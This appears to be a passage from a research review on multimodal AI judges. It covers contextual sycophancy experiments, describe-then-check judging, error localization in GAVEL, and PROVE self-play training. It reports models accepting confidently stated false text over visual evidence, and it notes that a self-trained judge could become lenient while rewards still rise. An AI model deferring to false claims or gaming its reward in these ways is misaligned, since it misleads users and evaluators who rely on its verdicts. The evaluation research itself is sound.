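Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested how much a misleading sentence next to an image affects multimodal models' answers, an effect they call contextual sycophancy. They used 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each with a question to which the commonsense answer is wrong. For each picture, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence supporting the commonsense answer.

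In the two-step versions, the model first describes the image. In a second call, it receives the description, the question and the false sentence, but not the image, and gives an answer.

| Model | Image only | Image and false text | Two steps, text shown in both | Two steps, text hidden in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
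| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard version | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |

GPT-5.1's score rose from 7.9% to 84.2% even though the second call had no access to the image, so the description must usually have contained the details needed for the answer. Perception was therefore not GPT-5.1's main problem. It could evidently see what was odd about most of the pictures and still gave the commonsense answer.

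The other five models did better with the false sentence than with the image alone. This may be partly because the prompt that came with the sentence also told them to prioritize the image, and partly because the sentence pointed them to the relevant detail. GPT-5.1 itself improved from 26.3% to 48.3% with a milder version of the false text. Naming a detail can therefore help a model find it, but a confident false statement about it can still mislead the model.

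The size of the effect depends heavily on which model writes the text. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 68.0% correctly with the image and text together. Accurate sentences by Gemini lowered its score from 26.3% to 17.8%, but Lai and Huang did not have people check those sentences, so some may have been less accurate than intended.

These models were answering questions, not judging captions, but a judge given a reference caption is in a similar position. If the reference confidently states something false, the judge may accept it without checking the image closely. Hiding the text until the judge has described the image might prevent this, though it made Kimi-K2.5 perform worse. The judge also needs to be told which part of the image to describe, so a neutral question such as "What colour is the wall?" may work better than "Is the wall green?"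 or no question.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses a related order of steps. Its judge describes the images, lists the claims in each response and checks them against its description, although it has the responses in its input from the start. On 500 image-editing pairs from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, these steps raised an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B from 62.4% to 66.2%. On 500 reasoning pairs, the gain was 1.7 points, which could be chance. After training, the judge averaged 77.0% on the whole benchmark, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. But if the judge overlooks the price tag when it describes the image, it has nothing to check a claim about the tag against.

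### Explaining an error and locating it

A judge can reach a correct verdict without using the relevant part of the image. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) therefore give models an image and a sentence about it, and ask them to detect errors, explain what is wrong and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. The test contains 5,606 sentences, for which human annotators wrote explanations and drew boxes.

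GPT-5 graded the explanations. The score for a model's box is the area it shares with the annotator's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of the same size score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width.

| Model | Explanation, out of 100 | Boxes with an overlap of at least 0.3 | Boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 34.1% | 17.4% |
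| GPT-5-mini | 70 | 32.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 15.1% | 12.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 | 17.3% | 10.3% |

GPT-5 explained errors fairly well, though it was grading its own explanations. It rarely located the errors precisely. Most models' boxes were typically about the right size, which implies that many were in the wrong place. GPT-5 may still have seen the errors, because writing down coordinates is a separate skill. A model may recognise that a dog is brown without being able to say exactly where it is.

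InternVL3.5-8B had the lowest average but scored 82 on the sentences without errors, compared with 58 for GPT-5. It apparently tends to accept any sentence it is given, whereas GPT-5 more often reports errors in correct sentences.

### PROVE: training a judge on altered captions

If a judge sees a detail but doesn't let it decide the verdict, training may help. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, tried this with PROVE, a method in which one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, plays three roles:

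1. It receives an image with a correct caption and changes one object, attribute, number or relation, for example "four divers" to "five divers".
2. As the judge, it decides whether the altered caption fits the image and explains its verdict.
3. It reads the explanation and repairs the caption.
4. As the judge again, it checks the repaired caption.

The alteration earns a reward if the judge wrongly accepts it, and a smaller one if the judge still rejects the caption after the repair. The repair earns a reward if the judge accepts it and another if the verdict has changed. Both roles lose some reward for large edits. Training uses a variant of GRPO.

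The judging role earns no reward, and no reward depends on whether its verdicts are correct. It improves only because the same parameters perform all three roles. The judge could become more lenient while the model still earned rewards, so its verdicts must be checked against outside labels. In one such check, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.6%.

| Training for Qwen3.5-2B | Average on four tests of fine-grained matching |
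|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| A fixed set of altered captions | 85.0 |
| Verdicts from a larger model | 86.3 |
| PROVE | 86.9 |

The four tests mostly use captions with the kinds of changes that PROVE trains on. The largest gain, from 74.6 to 81.8, came on ARO, which tests attributes and relations. PROVE beat training on a larger model's verdicts by only 0.6 points and used more computing time (88 GPU-hours against 73), but it can be used when no stronger judge is available. It did need correct captions to start from, and in a sample of its training captions, 90.1% were fully accurate.

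Over three training runs with PROVE, the average POPE score stayed at 89.6, and the score on ViVerBench, another test of verification, fell from 55.2 to 53.1. The researchers report that the judge still misperceives small or partly hidden objects and has trouble with relations in crowded scenes. PROVE seems to have taught the model to attend more to differences it could already perceive.

### What splitting can't supply, and what a closer look could

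The judge's verdict depends only on the claim and on the representation it forms of the image before reading the claim. If a price tag with a 3 and one with an 8 produce the same representation, the judge must give the same verdict about both on any given claim. Splitting a description into separate claims doesn't change that representation.

Adding up many verdicts doesn't solve this either, because it works only if the judge rejects false claims more often than true ones, and the judge can't do that for claims about this price. Splitting the description into claims can at least confine the problem to one of them, and letting the judge answer "can't tell" could keep that claim out of the score.

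Cropping the original image can help if the detail was lost when the program shrank it. Lai and Huang limited the longer edge of each image to 1,024 pixels, which would shrink a photograph 4,096 pixels wide to a quarter of its width and a digit in it from 24 pixels wide to 6. A crop 1,024 pixels wide from the original photograph keeps all 24. Enlarging the shrunken copy would not restore the lost pixels, though it might help a model that processes small areas too coarsely. Cropping cannot recover a digit that the camera blurred or that a banana covers.

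Drawing a box around the tag without enlarging it shows the judge where to look but doesn't make the digit any sharper.

Someone has to choose the region to crop. If the judge chooses, it may crop the wrong place, as GPT-5's boxes suggest, although a generous margin would make up for small errors. Training can help, since fine-tuning on GAVEL's data raised the share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 from 12.1% to 30.2%. If the describer chooses, it could pick a view that makes a false claim look true, as the single adviser did in the digit experiments. For some claims, a crop also removes the evidence. A close-up of the bananas can't show that the shop has no apples, that there are exactly three price tags, or that the bananas are left of the door.

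A closer view also doesn't remove the influence of the judge's expectations or the claim's wording. A judge that accepts "the bananas are yellow" when the bananas are blue may accept it in a close-up too. Even a model that is told what the image shows can answer incorrectly. In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions that require visual evidence, models received the correct evidence as written statements. Their average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.5%, but reached only 54.8% on the hard questions. A crop or a box would probably help less on questions like these, because the model would still have to read the image itself.
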